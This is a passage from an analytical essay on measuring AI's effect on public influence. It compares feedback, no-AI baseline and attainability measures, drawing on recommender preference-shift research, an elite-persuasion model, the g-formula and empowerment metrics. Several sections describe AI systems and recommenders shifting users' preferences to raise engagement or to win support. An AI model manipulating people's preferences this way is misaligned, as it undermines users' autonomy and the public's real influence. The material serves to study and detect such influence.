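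- Inner coherence: the system does not set a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another by more than a set amount.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person would not much prefer some other course that was readily available.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have gone under a reference policy, both at each date and in total.
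- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences are not expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it favors keeping their options open.

The worked example shows why reflective endorsement is not enough by itself. After ten periods, the outcome is close to what the public then wants, and the early outcomes of 50 and 40 were far too generous by that standard. Kanwal and Tran define endorsement by a person's preferences at the end of the period, so a system can do well on this condition by changing the preferences later used to evaluate it.

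Bounded influence would catch the problem. Support would have stayed at 100 without the AI system, so the gap is 20 points after one period and 36 after two. The system would break a 30-point limit in the second period. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap at each date, so it would eventually catch slow drift too.

But this condition requires an estimate of what people would have wanted under a different policy, as a baseline measure does. Kanwal and Tran leave the reference policy open, so it could be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works badly if existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. As a standard for acceptable change, Constructive Alignment therefore relies on feedback but adds a baseline where feedback alone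 would fail.

Epistemic integrity does not require such a baseline, because a researcher can compare people's beliefs with the facts. It would rule out persuading people with lies, or with selected truths that leave them with false beliefs. It would still allow a system to change what people care about, as long as their beliefs stayed accurate.

### The charge of circularity

Critics of the feedback approach say that a government can't get its authority from a public will it created. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that the usual justification for democracy assumes citizens who know what they want, interpret the facts correctly and reach their conclusions independently of pressure groups and propaganda. He called opinions imposed on voters a "manufactured will" and wrote that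 they cannot serve as "ultimate data of the democratic process".

Schumpeter and the constructivists agree on much of the psychology. Schumpeter pointed out that even ordinary shoppers have vaguer wants than economics textbooks suggest, and that advertising easily influences them. The two sides disagree about what this implies. No electorate could be completely independent of persuasion, so the lack of complete independence can't distinguish a manipulated public from an ordinary one.

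Schumpeter also gives an example that counts against judging a government by whether people later approve. In 1801 and 1802 Napoleon, then a military dictator, imposed a religious settlement on France. Neither opponents of the Church nor devout Catholics could have agreed to it, and Schumpeter thought a democratic attempt would probably have ended in deadlock. Once it was imposed, though, most people could accept it, and it made Napoleon more popular. The settlement would score well on later approval, although the people had very little say in it.

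Lindblom's "circularity" is a similar charge against business. In *Politics and Markets*, he also called wants that elites have shaped "controlled volitions." The book's review in The New York Review of Books describes his contrast between market democracies and communist regimes, whose rulers believe they have the correct theory and so can ignore what their subjects want. Rulers who need votes have a reason to shape what people want because they can't ignore it.

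Lindblom had earlier helped develop the view that competition among elites keeps democracies free. According to *Charles E. Lindblom*, he came to think this protection weakens when some elites gain decisive advantages and begin to collude. This is also a problem for Hayek's argument, because competition among persuaders protects people only on questions where the persuaders disagree. For example, carmakers compete over which car people should buy, but none of them will pay for advertisements that encourage people to take the bus instead.

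Lukes counted shaping what people want as a form of power, along with winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda. Shaping wants may leave no trace in the record of decisions. A feedback measure falls when someone uses this power, but as the worked example showed, it falls just as far when people lose interest on their own.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) applies the charge to AI. Sahoo argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but that cultural change is "self-concealing" because culture supplies the standards by which people would judge it. Elections, consumer boycotts and public consultations all rely on people noticing a loss, so Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, to help set rules before AI systems spread.

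The argument identifies a weakness in relying on complaints. But Sahoo cites no population that has lost its own standards in this way without noticing, and such a case would be hard to find if the argument is right. Taken too far, the argument would make contentment count as evidence of capture. Critics of circularity therefore also need a way to tell when people have not been manipulated.

### Kunievsky's model of a persuading elite

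In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models what circularity would look like if persuasion became cheap. In each period, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change in the next period. It can enact a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. A tie goes to the elite, on the reasoning that it would need to win over only a minuscule share of the public to break it. Before the decision, the elite can pay to change public opinion, and each additional point of change costs more than the one before.

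In the last period, the elite has no future to plan for, so it only compares the benefit of getting its policy with the cost of bringing support to 50 percent. It never buys more support than that, because the extra would cost money and gain it nothing. Suppose the benefit is 4 and the cost is 100x², where x is the shift in opinion as a fraction of the public. If AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, the cost falls to 25x².

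| Initial support for the elite's policy | Shift needed | Cost at 100x² | Cost at 25x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15 points | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 25 points | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 45 points | 20.25 | 5.06 |

The elite will shift opinion only up to the distance at which cost equals benefit, which is 20 points at the higher cost and 40 at the lower one. At the higher cost, it moves support to 50 percent from 35 percent but not from 25 percent, because the cost of 6.25 is more than the policy is worth. At the lower cost, it moves support from both starting points, but not from very low levels such as 5 percent. So at the higher cost, the elite gets its way whether it is for the policy or against it if initial support is between 30 and 70 percent. At the lower cost, that range widens to between 10 and 90 percent.

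Here the feedback measure detects how the cost of persuasion changes the public's influence, which a fixed-preference measure misses. Suppose we raise initial support for a policy from 20 to 80 percent and then let the elite respond. At the higher cost, the outcome changes from rejection to adoption, whatever the elite wants. At the lower cost, the elite gets its preferred outcome in both cases, so the change in initial support has no effect. If we instead hold support fixed, the policy fails at 49 percent and passes at 51 percent, whatever persuasion costs.

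In this model, the elite has to change opinion before it can change policy, so a researcher who compared final opinion with policy would never find policy going against a majority. But the elite chose that opinion, and when it stops shifting opinion at exactly 50 percent support, its policy doesn't have a majority either.

With more than one period, the elite has a reason to keep the public divided. Suppose 40 percent support a policy that the elite currently opposes. The elite already has its way, but there is a one-half chance that it will want the policy next period. If it does nothing now and later wants the policy, it will have to pay 1 to raise support by ten points, so its expected cost is 0.5. Raising support to 43.3 percent now costs 0.11 and reduces the expected later cost to 0.22, for a total of 0.33 (ignoring discounting). The elite therefore spends money to shrink the majority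 that agrees with it. Kunievsky proves that, even with an unlimited horizon, a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split and keeps it there once it is reached.

Kunievsky also concludes that cheaper persuasion makes the elite move the public faster toward an even split. The proof lowers the cost of persuasion today but holds the value of future positions fixed. If later persuasion also becomes cheaper, the elite has less reason to move the public early. In the example, it moves the public from 40 to 43.3 percent at either cost. But cheaper persuasion does lead the elite to intervene from more starting positions. If the public starts at 25 percent, the elite does nothing at the higher cost but moves it to 33.3 percent at the lower one. In Kunievsky's numerical results for the unlimited horizon, the elite also intervenes over a wider range when costs fall.

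The incentives change when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power, because a divided public is also easy for the rival to win over. Suppose support is at 65 percent, the elite in power wants the policy, and shifting a fraction x of the public costs 100x². The rival could bring support down to 50 percent for 2.25. If the elite in power first pays 0.25 to raise support to 70 percent, the rival would have to pay 4 to gain 4, and in the model it doesn't try. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks", and they push the public toward agreement. If persuasion costs a quarter as much, the same protection requires 90 percent support. In the long version of the game, which Kunievsky solved numerically, neither elite can deter the other when persuasion costs very little, and opinion again converges on an even split.

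Competition between elites doesn't necessarily return influence to the public. A survey at a semi-lock would show a firm majority that gets what it wants, even though one elite built that majority to keep the other from changing the policy.

A theoretical model of this kind can show that a mechanism is coherent, and that majority rule and congruence do not guarantee public influence. It can't show how much persuasion costs, whether elites actually plan this way, or whether the mechanism has contributed to polarization in any real country. In Kunievsky's model, opinion also stays wherever the elite last put it, and nobody changes their mind because a policy worked badly. The model therefore leaves out the learning that makes feedback attractive, and it probably overstates how long an elite could keep the public supporting a failing policy.

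### Telling learning from steering

Kunievsky does not specify the elite's motives. A benevolent elite might know which policy serves the public and persuade people to support it, while a self-serving one might want policies that enrich its members. The mathematics is the same for both, so a researcher who recorded only opinions, policies and spending on persuasion could not tell the two apart.

Defenders of feedback therefore also need to know what the changes in opinion depend on. One reasonable test is whether opinion would have moved differently if events had gone differently. In the free bus example, people who were learning from the trial would have turned against it if the buses had come late. If support would have risen to 70 percent either way, something other than experience caused the rise. Researchers could compare towns where similar trials went well with towns where they went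 badly. They could also give an AI assistant good and bad results from the same trial and see whether its advice changes.

They also need to know who else could reach the public. Hayek's defense requires rival persuaders, and Disch's standard requires that people can object. So a feedback reading should come with evidence of how many people heard the opposing case from someone with a reason to make it well.

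Dividing a change in preferences among its causes is hard because the effect of one cause can depend on the others. In the original version of the worked example, support falls to 10.7 after ten periods when adaptation and persuasion act together, but only to 34.9 when either acts alone at the same strength. Persuasion therefore accounts for about 24 points of the fall if adaptation is also at work, and about 65 points if it isn't. Both figures are correct, so a defender should report both.

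Even with all this information, the test can misclassify resignation as learning. The residents who stopped wanting their bus line after the council closed it might well have kept wanting it if the buses had kept running. Their preference changed in response to the outcome, as it does when people learn, but they had only got used to the loss. To distinguish resignation from learning, a defender of feedback also needs a standard for when a changed preference is a person's own.

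## The case for comparing with preferences people would have had without AI

A researcher using a baseline measure judges outcomes by what people would have wanted without AI, and so doesn't have to sort their changes of mind into learning and resignation. Changes that would have happened anyway don't count as AI influence. Suppose support for banning phones in a town's schools rises from 40 to 70 percent over five years, but would have risen to 65 percent without AI as residents had children, read studies and talked to teachers. The researcher would then attribute only five of the 30 percentage points to AI.

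The same reasoning applies to residents who get used to losing a bus line. If the council would have closed the line without AI, residents would have got used to the loss anyway, and none of the change in their preferences counts as AI influence. If the line closed only because an AI system planned the routes, all of the change counts. In both cases, the researcher doesn't have to decide whether the residents' new preference is reasonable.

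As the worked example showed, the other measures can't separate such cases. The baseline measure is also an ordinary causal estimate, like the one doctors get in a drug trial by comparing patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. It shows how much AI changed what people want, but not whether the change was for the better, since a good chemistry tutor also changes what pupils want.

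### Natural preference shifts

The method comes from research on recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that before companies release a recommender, they should estimate how it would change its users. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more content exists for them. A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving users toward those preferences.

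To separate this from ordinary change, Carroll and colleagues needed to know how users would change without the recommender. Ideally, they would have observed people who could take in all the available content, with nothing selected for them. No such people exist, so they used a recommender that picks content at random. They called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

Their method predicts these shifts from interaction logs, which record the items a recommender showed and the one the user picked. The logs don't record preferences, so Carroll and colleagues assumed that the better an item fits what a user wants, the more likely the user is to pick it. They then trained a neural network that takes a user's history and outputs a probability for each thing the user might now want. Together with this assumption, the probabilities give a prediction of the user's next choice, and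 training adjusts the network until the predictions match the choices users made.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a researcher has it select the next items, simulates the user's choice among them, adds both to the history and repeats. The forecast is the average over many such runs. Running the same procedure with randomly selected items gives the natural shifts.

Carroll and colleagues also needed a way to say how far apart two paths are. They represented an item as a list of numbers x and a user's preferences as a list u, so that the product x·u is the item's value to that user. Their distance is

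D = Σ (x·u − x·u*)

where the sum runs over the items the user picked, u is what the user wanted at the time and u* is what the user would have wanted on the comparison path. If a video is worth 0.9 to a user now but would have been worth 0.2 without the recommender, it adds 0.7. They used two comparison paths, the natural shifts and the user's initial preferences.

No one can observe real preferences directly, so the tests used simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable when their preferences were near 80°, and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. With random content, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward 80°. A recommender trained on long-term engagement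 instead drove preferences to the other side of the circle.

The table gives the total value of the items users picked, according to three sets of preferences. The last column gives D, the distance from the natural shifts, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Recommender trained on | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
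| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for both distances | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Someone who looked only at current preferences would choose the second recommender. But the same users would have given its content a negative value if they had seen random content instead. The penalty removed most of that gap and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. With the penalty, the recommended items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than the ones they held by then (5.28), so the penalty partly tied the recommender to what users used to want.

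These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a company wouldn't have. When Carroll and colleagues scored the long-term recommender with their trained network instead, its value by natural preferences came out at 2.05 rather than −1.09. The network still ranked it below the penalized recommender, but made a harmful recommender look mildly good. The network also had favorable training data, because half of the 10,000 histories came from a recommender that showed random content four-fifths of the time, which is very close to the baseline. Few real platforms have logs like that. The simulation shows that the method can work if users behave roughly as assumed, but nobody has established that real users do.

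Another difficulty is that existing users have already spent years with earlier recommenders, so a forecast that starts from their present preferences treats the effects of those years as natural. Carroll and colleagues therefore added a second procedure, which infers a user's initial preferences from later behavior and runs the simulation forward from there. Its estimates were generally somewhat less accurate.

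Later research has extended the idea. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) distinguishes the effects of changing a recommender from what would have happened to a particular user who had behaved differently under the same past recommender. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who notice their preferences drifting from their "innate" ones and ignore some recommendations to limit the drift. If everyone else follows the recommendations passively, such a user does better by adjusting the share they ignore over time than by keeping it fixed.

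### Which absence?

"Without AI" can mean a world in which nobody had AI, today's world with one system removed, or a feed that is random or chronological. Some researchers might also settle for preferences that a survey recorded before a certain date. The rows below show how much this choice matters in the invented society from the worked example. In every row, the public gets 5.4 units of the policy at period ten, and only the comparison changes.

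| Comparison | What people would want at period ten | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system never existed | 100 | 94.6 |
| It never existed, but a human persuader half as strong did | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| It ran the policy but never persuaded anyone | 34.9 | 29.5 |
| It disappeared after period five | 32.8 | 27.4 |
| Preferences recorded at period five | 32.8 | 27.4 |

The last two rows agree only because nobody in this society changes their mind without AI. In a real society, people would have kept learning after the AI disappeared, while the recorded preferences would have stayed the same. A survey from before chatbots can't include opinions about anything that happened afterwards. AI also influenced the opinions it did record, because recommender systems had already been choosing people's news for years.

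Losing a system can leave people with different preferences than they would have had if they had never used it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching the social network's algorithm on changed some political opinions but that switching it off did not change them back. One likely reason is that people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to, so their chronological feed still included posts from those accounts. A researcher who used that feed as the baseline would miss this part of the algorithm's influence. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from those who had kept the default.

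Even in a short study, researchers have to define what counts as "no AI". In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the group without AI could use Google, but the researchers turned off its AI summaries and blocked the main chatbot sites. They acknowledged that students don't normally search this way. AI may also have written some of the pages those students found.

The best comparison depends on the decision. A company about to release a new recommender needs to know what users would want if it kept the old one. A government considering a ban needs to know what would happen if people lost a system they already have. To say how much influence a society has lost to AI overall, researchers need to compare it with a world in which nobody had AI, which is the hardest to estimate. They can't estimate it by removing one system at a time and adding up the effects. Five assistants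 that all give the same advice about a referendum might together decide the result, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing because its users would move to the other four.

### Objections to the no-AI comparison

People lose skills they don't use, and this can distort the comparison. If someone relies on an assistant to summarize the news for five years and then loses access to it, they may be out of practice at finding and comparing reports. For a while, their opinions would rest on less information than those of someone who never had an assistant. A baseline estimated from such people gets worse the longer they have relied on AI, which makes AI look better by comparison.

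How much skill people lose is still unclear, and it seems to depend on how they use AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports that students with ChatGPT performed better but retained less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial with 211 undergraduates, those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test, and a smaller gain remained after they lost access. Most of them had used it to explain concepts. Both studies are about students learning new material, so they provide little evidence about adults who stop practicing an old skill for years. It is safest to estimate the baseline from people who never used the system, where such people exist.

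Without AI, other persuaders may also have more influence on people's preferences. Gauthier and colleagues found that news organizations wrote about 27 percent of the posts in people's chronological feeds on X but only 11 percent in their algorithmic feeds. Political activists wrote 22 percent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27 percent in the algorithmic ones. So a user who turns the algorithm off is still influenced, but more by journalists and less by activists.

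A defender can accept this, since the measure is meant to show what AI adds to the influences people would face anyway. But suppose an AI system talks the public out of a policy, and a television network would have done the same if the AI had not. The measured AI influence is then zero, although the AI did all the persuading. The public is no freer than if the network had never existed, so a small gap between people's actual preferences and the baseline is not evidence that their preferences are their own.

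The way people's preferences would have formed without AI may also be unjust. Suppose that a government controls the newspapers and 80 percent of citizens support it. Then chatbots become available, people learn from them about the government's corruption, and support falls to 50 percent. If we judge by the preferences people would have had without AI, the government deserves to stay in office.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why no formula can settle which preferences should count. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want them in his "natural" state, but he does once he has seen them, and he returns to his natural state if the system stops. Most people would side with the natural Bob. But the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that seems welcome. For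 instance, Bob might dread piano lessons but love them once he takes them. Which of his preferences should count depends on whether the example involves conspiracy theories or piano lessons, and the model doesn't include that information.

One could replace the no-AI baseline with a better one, such as what citizens would want if they had a free press. That may be the right standard for some purposes, but the researcher then has to decide what counts as better, and the no-AI baseline was attractive because it avoided such decisions. It seems more useful to keep the descriptive baseline and treat the gap as a measure of how much AI changed people's preferences. In the censored-press example, the 30-point fall is then the effect of the chatbots, and people can argue separately about whether to welcome it.

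### Experiments

The most direct way to estimate a baseline is to take AI away from a random group of people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to give up the assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites, and participants answered several rounds of surveys. The study measured well-being and social life, but researchers could use the same design to study political or consumer preferences.

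Because people were assigned to the groups at random, other differences between the groups should be small. But the result applies only to people who would accept the payment, which probably excludes those who depend on AI most. It also measures the effect of losing AI for two weeks. The worked example and the X experiment both suggest that this can differ greatly from the effect of never having had AI.

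To estimate the effect of never having a system, a company could keep a small random group of new users off it from their first day. A recommender company could give one new user in a hundred a random feed for a year and survey everyone at the same intervals. This would measure Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts without a simulation. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes random recommendations as a source of unbiased data, but warns that randomized experiments don't suit every situation. A random feed is dull, so many people in the group would leave, and those who stayed would no longer be typical.

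Researchers without a company's help can use automated accounts. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), bots first watched the same videos as a real user. One bot then kept following that user's history, while the others followed simple rules, such as always picking the top recommendation or picking one at random. Comparing the bots separates the recommender's effect on what people watch from the effect of their own choices. But bots have no preferences, so this method can only measure changes in exposure.

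Chatbots and many recommenders choose outputs partly at random, so ordinary use already contains small experiments. Two people may ask the same question and by chance get different answers. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that companies also log content a system could have shown but did not, along with how likely each alternative was. With such logs, researchers can estimate how one answer affects people compared with another. But both answers come from the same system, so if every likely answer favors the same side, researchers learn almost nothing about what people would think without the system.

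### Robins's g-formula

Where experiments are impossible, researchers can survey the same people repeatedly and record which of them use AI. But AI use changes opinions, and opinions then affect who keeps using AI. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook, calls this treatment-confounder feedback. Researchers can describe it without circularity by using separate variables for each period, so that use in the first year affects opinion at the end of that year, which affects use in the second year. Standard statistical adjustments still give wrong answers, so the epidemiologist James Robins developed the g-formula to handle this feedback.

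In an invented example, a survey follows 2,000 people for two years. In the first year, a randomly chosen half of them use an AI assistant that argues against a policy. After that year, each person either supports or opposes the policy. Opponents like what the assistant tells them, so 75 percent of them use it in the second year, compared with 25 percent of supporters. Final support is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

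| Used AI in year 1 | Opinion after year 1 | People | Final support without AI in year 2 | Final support with AI in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Support | 600 | 80 | 70 |
| No | Oppose | 400 | 40 | 30 |
| Yes | Support | 400 | 80 | 70 |
| Yes | Oppose | 600 | 40 | 30 |

Comparing people who never used the assistant with people who used it in both years exaggerates the assistant's effect, because people who already opposed the policy were more likely to use it in the second year. Each group has 550 people. Average final support is 72.7 among those who never used the assistant and 37.3 among those who used it in both years, a difference of about 35 points.

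A researcher might therefore compare only people who had the same opinion after the first year, but this would understate the assistant's effect. The difference is then 10 points among supporters and 10 among opponents, which leaves out the effect of the assistant turning some supporters into opponents during the first year.

With the g-formula, the researcher works forward in time. If nobody had used the assistant in the first year, 60 percent would have supported the policy after it. If nobody had used it in the second year either, average final support would have been 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. If everyone had used it in both years, only 40 percent would have been supporters midway, and final support would have been 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46. The assistant's effect is 18 points. In general, the expected result for a pattern of use a₀ in the first year and a₁ in the second is

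Σ P(m | a₀) × E(Y | a₀, m, a₁)

where m is the opinion after the first year, Y is final support and the sum runs over the possible values of m. The formula uses the midway opinions that the first year's use would have produced, and ignores how those opinions affected actual use in the second year.

Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017) get the same pattern in *An Introduction to G Methods*, using invented data on a million people with HIV. The simple comparison gives a treatment effect on immune cell counts of 60.9, the standard adjustment gives 42.6, and the correct answer is 50.0.

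Standard adjustment can even produce an effect where none exists. *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary trial of a treatment that does nothing for anyone. Patients treated twice still appear 13.3 points less healthy than untreated patients before adjustment, and 8 points less healthy after it. The g-formula correctly gives zero. The 8 points come from a hidden difference between patients. In opinion research, people who still support a policy after a year of hearing an assistant argue against it are probably unusually committed. Comparing them with supporters who never used the assistant partly compares committed supporters with average ones.

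Naimi and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method. First, "using AI" must mean the same thing in the data as in the imagined scenario, which is doubtful when companies change their models every few months. Second, the data must include everything that affects both AI use and later opinions. Third, the data must include both users and non-users of AI among every kind of person. Researchers can check the third assumption but not the second, as *gfoRmula*, an article on software for the method, points out.

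The assumption about measurement is easier to defend for recommenders than for chatbots. A recommender chooses what to show from recorded data, so a researcher with the full logs knows everything that affected its choices, but people start using a chatbot for reasons that nobody records. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method has this advantage because it deals with recommenders. It also works forward one step at a time, applying a different recommender at each step.

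### People who never use AI

These methods mostly assume that one person's AI use doesn't affect anyone else, but it usually does affect other people's opinions. Someone who has never used a chatbot still talks to colleagues who have, reads articles that AI helped to write and lives under laws that other people's votes produced. Suppose AI lowers support for a policy by ten points among users and, through them, by six points among everyone else. An experiment that compares the two groups would find an effect of four points, although AI lowered support by at least six points in both.

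Recommenders create a similar link directly. In Mollabagher's model, social recommenders use a person's network of friends to infer what that person might like, so one user's choices can change what another sees.

Researchers can reduce the problem by randomizing whole schools or towns instead of individuals. People without an assistant would then mostly talk to others without one. This design requires many schools or towns, and it doesn't remove national influences such as television or federal law. In a society that has adopted AI everywhere, no group is unexposed. If AI pushes everyone in the same direction, the measured difference will usually be smaller than the full effect.

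Surveys can also change the preferences they are meant to record. Psychological research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that people often form an opinion when someone asks for it. A person who answers questions about a carbon tax every three months may start reading about carbon taxes. If both groups in an experiment get the same questions, some of this effect cancels out, but not all of it does if people with AI ask a chatbot about the survey topics and the others don't.

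Gauthier and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine only in the final survey, so the first survey could not have prompted people to think about those topics. But this meant they could not measure how each person's opinions on them changed. Researchers could also skip the first survey for a random part of each group and check whether those people's final answers differ from the rest.

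### Baselines after decades

Estimating what people would have preferred without AI becomes harder with time. As AI spreads, fewer people remain who have never used it, and those people are likely to be unusual in other ways. Children who grow up with AI have no earlier preferences to compare. Small uncertainties also grow. Suppose researchers know only that, without AI, support for a policy would have fallen by between 1 and 3 percent a year. If support began at 100, the baseline is between 74 and 90 after ten years, and between 22 and 61 after fifty. If actual support is 40 after fifty years, researchers can't tell whether AI has raised or lowered it.

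Researchers could avoid such long projections by running a new experiment each year and reporting only how far AI moved opinion in that year. This is probably the most reliable use of a baseline, but the yearly figure can be small even when the total is large. In the tenth period of the worked example, the AI system lowers support by only 2.7 points, because it has already removed most of the support. The ten figures add up to the full loss of 89.3 points in that society, where nothing else changes anyone's mind. In a real society, some effects of AI would fade and others would build on each other, so the yearly figures would not add up to the total.

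## The case for counting what people could obtain whatever they wanted

The longer a society has lived with AI, the harder it is to estimate what its people would have wanted without it. Researchers who use an attainability measure don't need that estimate, because they count what people could bring about, whatever those people actually want.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a reason for leaving it out. He had first described people as free when nobody stops them from doing what they want, and later realized that they could then free themselves by wanting less. The political philosopher Philip Pettit reconstructs the argument with a prisoner as the example:

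1. Suppose that people are free as long as nobody frustrates their preferences.
2. A prisoner who wants to leave is then unfree, because the guards keep the door locked.
3. If the prisoner comes to prefer the cell, nobody frustrates that preference, so the prisoner is now free.
4. But the door is still locked, and it is absurd to think that prisoners can free themselves by coming to like prison.

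The supposition must therefore be false. Whether people are free also depends on whether they could get things they don't currently want.

A population can't gain influence by coming to want what it will get anyway. Suppose an AI-run transport agency will run 20 bus lines whatever residents want. Residents want 30 at first, but over several years they lose interest in buses and come to want 20. If influence meant getting what one wants, they would have gained a great deal of it. But the agency would still run 20 lines if they wanted 10 or 40, so they had no influence before and have none now.

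This rules out congruence as a measure of influence, but not a fixed-preference measure, which would be zero throughout. A less welcome consequence of the argument is that if people can't gain influence merely by changing what they want, they also seem unable to lose it that way, even when an AI system changes their minds.

The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly about well-being. His capability approach judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as getting an education, rather than by how satisfied they are. According to LibreTexts, Sen rejected happiness as a measure because hungry or sick people can still be happy if they have "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies".

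Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, shows how the problem returns when a measure of freedom relies on preferences. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but he comes to prefer farming after a new government bans medical education. Some formal rankings count only the options that a person likes best. On these rankings, the ban reduces Bob's freedom if we use his original preferences, because it removes his favorite option, but not if we use his new ones, because he can still farm. A count of the jobs open to Bob would fall from two to one, whatever he thinks of them.

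### Heitzig and Potham's metric

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a formula for this kind of counting. Heitzig and Potham designed it as part of an objective for AI systems, but researchers could also use it to measure people's power. The formula calculates, in three steps, roughly how many goals a person could reach. It doesn't use people's actual preferences because these change and are difficult to infer.

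A goal here is a set of possible states of the world, such as all the states in which a town has a swimming pool. A person's ability to reach it is the probability that the world ends up in one of those states.

Next, Heitzig and Potham allow for human limits. The modeled person acts partly out of habit, makes mistakes when comparing options and may be wrong about what other people will do. The person also prepares for the worst the AI system could do within its commitments. They then calculate how often such a person would succeed, given what the AI system and other people would really do.

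Finally, they combine the probabilities into a score W, measured in bits:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Here V(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g if they pursue it, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. The examples below use ζ = 2.

If a person can reach any of k goals with certainty, each goal adds 1 to the sum, so the score is log₂ k. Two such goals give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. Because the score is a logarithm, the scores of independent choices add up. A town that can choose among eight sites and four designs for a school has 32 combinations, so it scores 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

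The table treats the town's residents as a single person and covers only the choice of site.

| Situation | Chance of getting the site they want | Sum | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents can have any of eight sites | 1 for each site | 8 | 3 |
| An AI system rules out four sites | 1 for four sites, 0 for the others | 4 | 2 |
| An AI system gets 30 percent of requests wrong | 0.7 for each site | 3.92 | 1.97 |
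| Residents must press one of eight unlabeled buttons | 0.125 for each site | 0.125 | −3 |

An AI system that gets 30 percent of requests wrong lowers Heitzig and Potham's score for the residents about as much as one that rules out half the sites. The last row resembles an example in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, in which an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe but doesn't explain the buttons. A researcher who counted the outcomes the buttons can produce would give the residents the highest possible score. Heitzig and Potham's score is low because residents who don't know what the buttons do rarely get what they want.

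### The 2026 follow-ups

Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a firmer basis for the formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They list seven requirements for a score of individual power. For example, adding a goal the person cannot reach must not change the score, and the scores of independent choices must add up. They prove that only a formula of this form, with an exponent above 1, meets all seven. They also discount goals that take longer to reach.

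One of their results is that more options can leave people with less power. Suppose a person choosing from a menu makes more mistakes as the menu grows. At one plausible level of accuracy, they find the option they want 83 percent of the time among five options, 53 percent among 19 and 17 percent among 100. Their power scores are then 1.80, 2.40 and 1.51 bits, and no other menu length scores higher than 19. A government that replaced a short form with a hundred settings could therefore reduce its citizens' power.

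Heitzig and Potham combine the scores of different people in a way that protects those with the least power. If I is one person's score, the combined score is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and a higher ξ means more aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two residents who have 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the total number of bits is the same, but the combined score is about −0.02. An average would hide this difference, which matters if AI gives its owners much more power and everyone else less.

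Another follow-up, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), compares this approach with empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens, without reference to goals. It proves that people who can reach many goals must also have a good deal of empowerment, but the reverse isn't true. The eight unlabeled buttons give residents 3 bits of empowerment, because each button reliably produces a different site.

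Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Suppose someone rewires the town's system so that residents who ask for site 1 get site 2, those who ask for site 2 get site 3, and so on, and those who ask for site 8 get site 1. An observer who knows the wiring can tell from the new school's location which site residents asked for, but residents who keep asking for the site they want never get it. Responsiveness measures can mislead in the same way, because an outcome can depend completely on what people want without ever matching it.

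In simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring real systems by comparing how often users achieve what they are pursuing with how often they would by chance. This is practical when users state their goals, as when they ask an assistant to book a train, but it would be harder for a news feed, where they may not state any.

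### Decisive groups and control of the agenda

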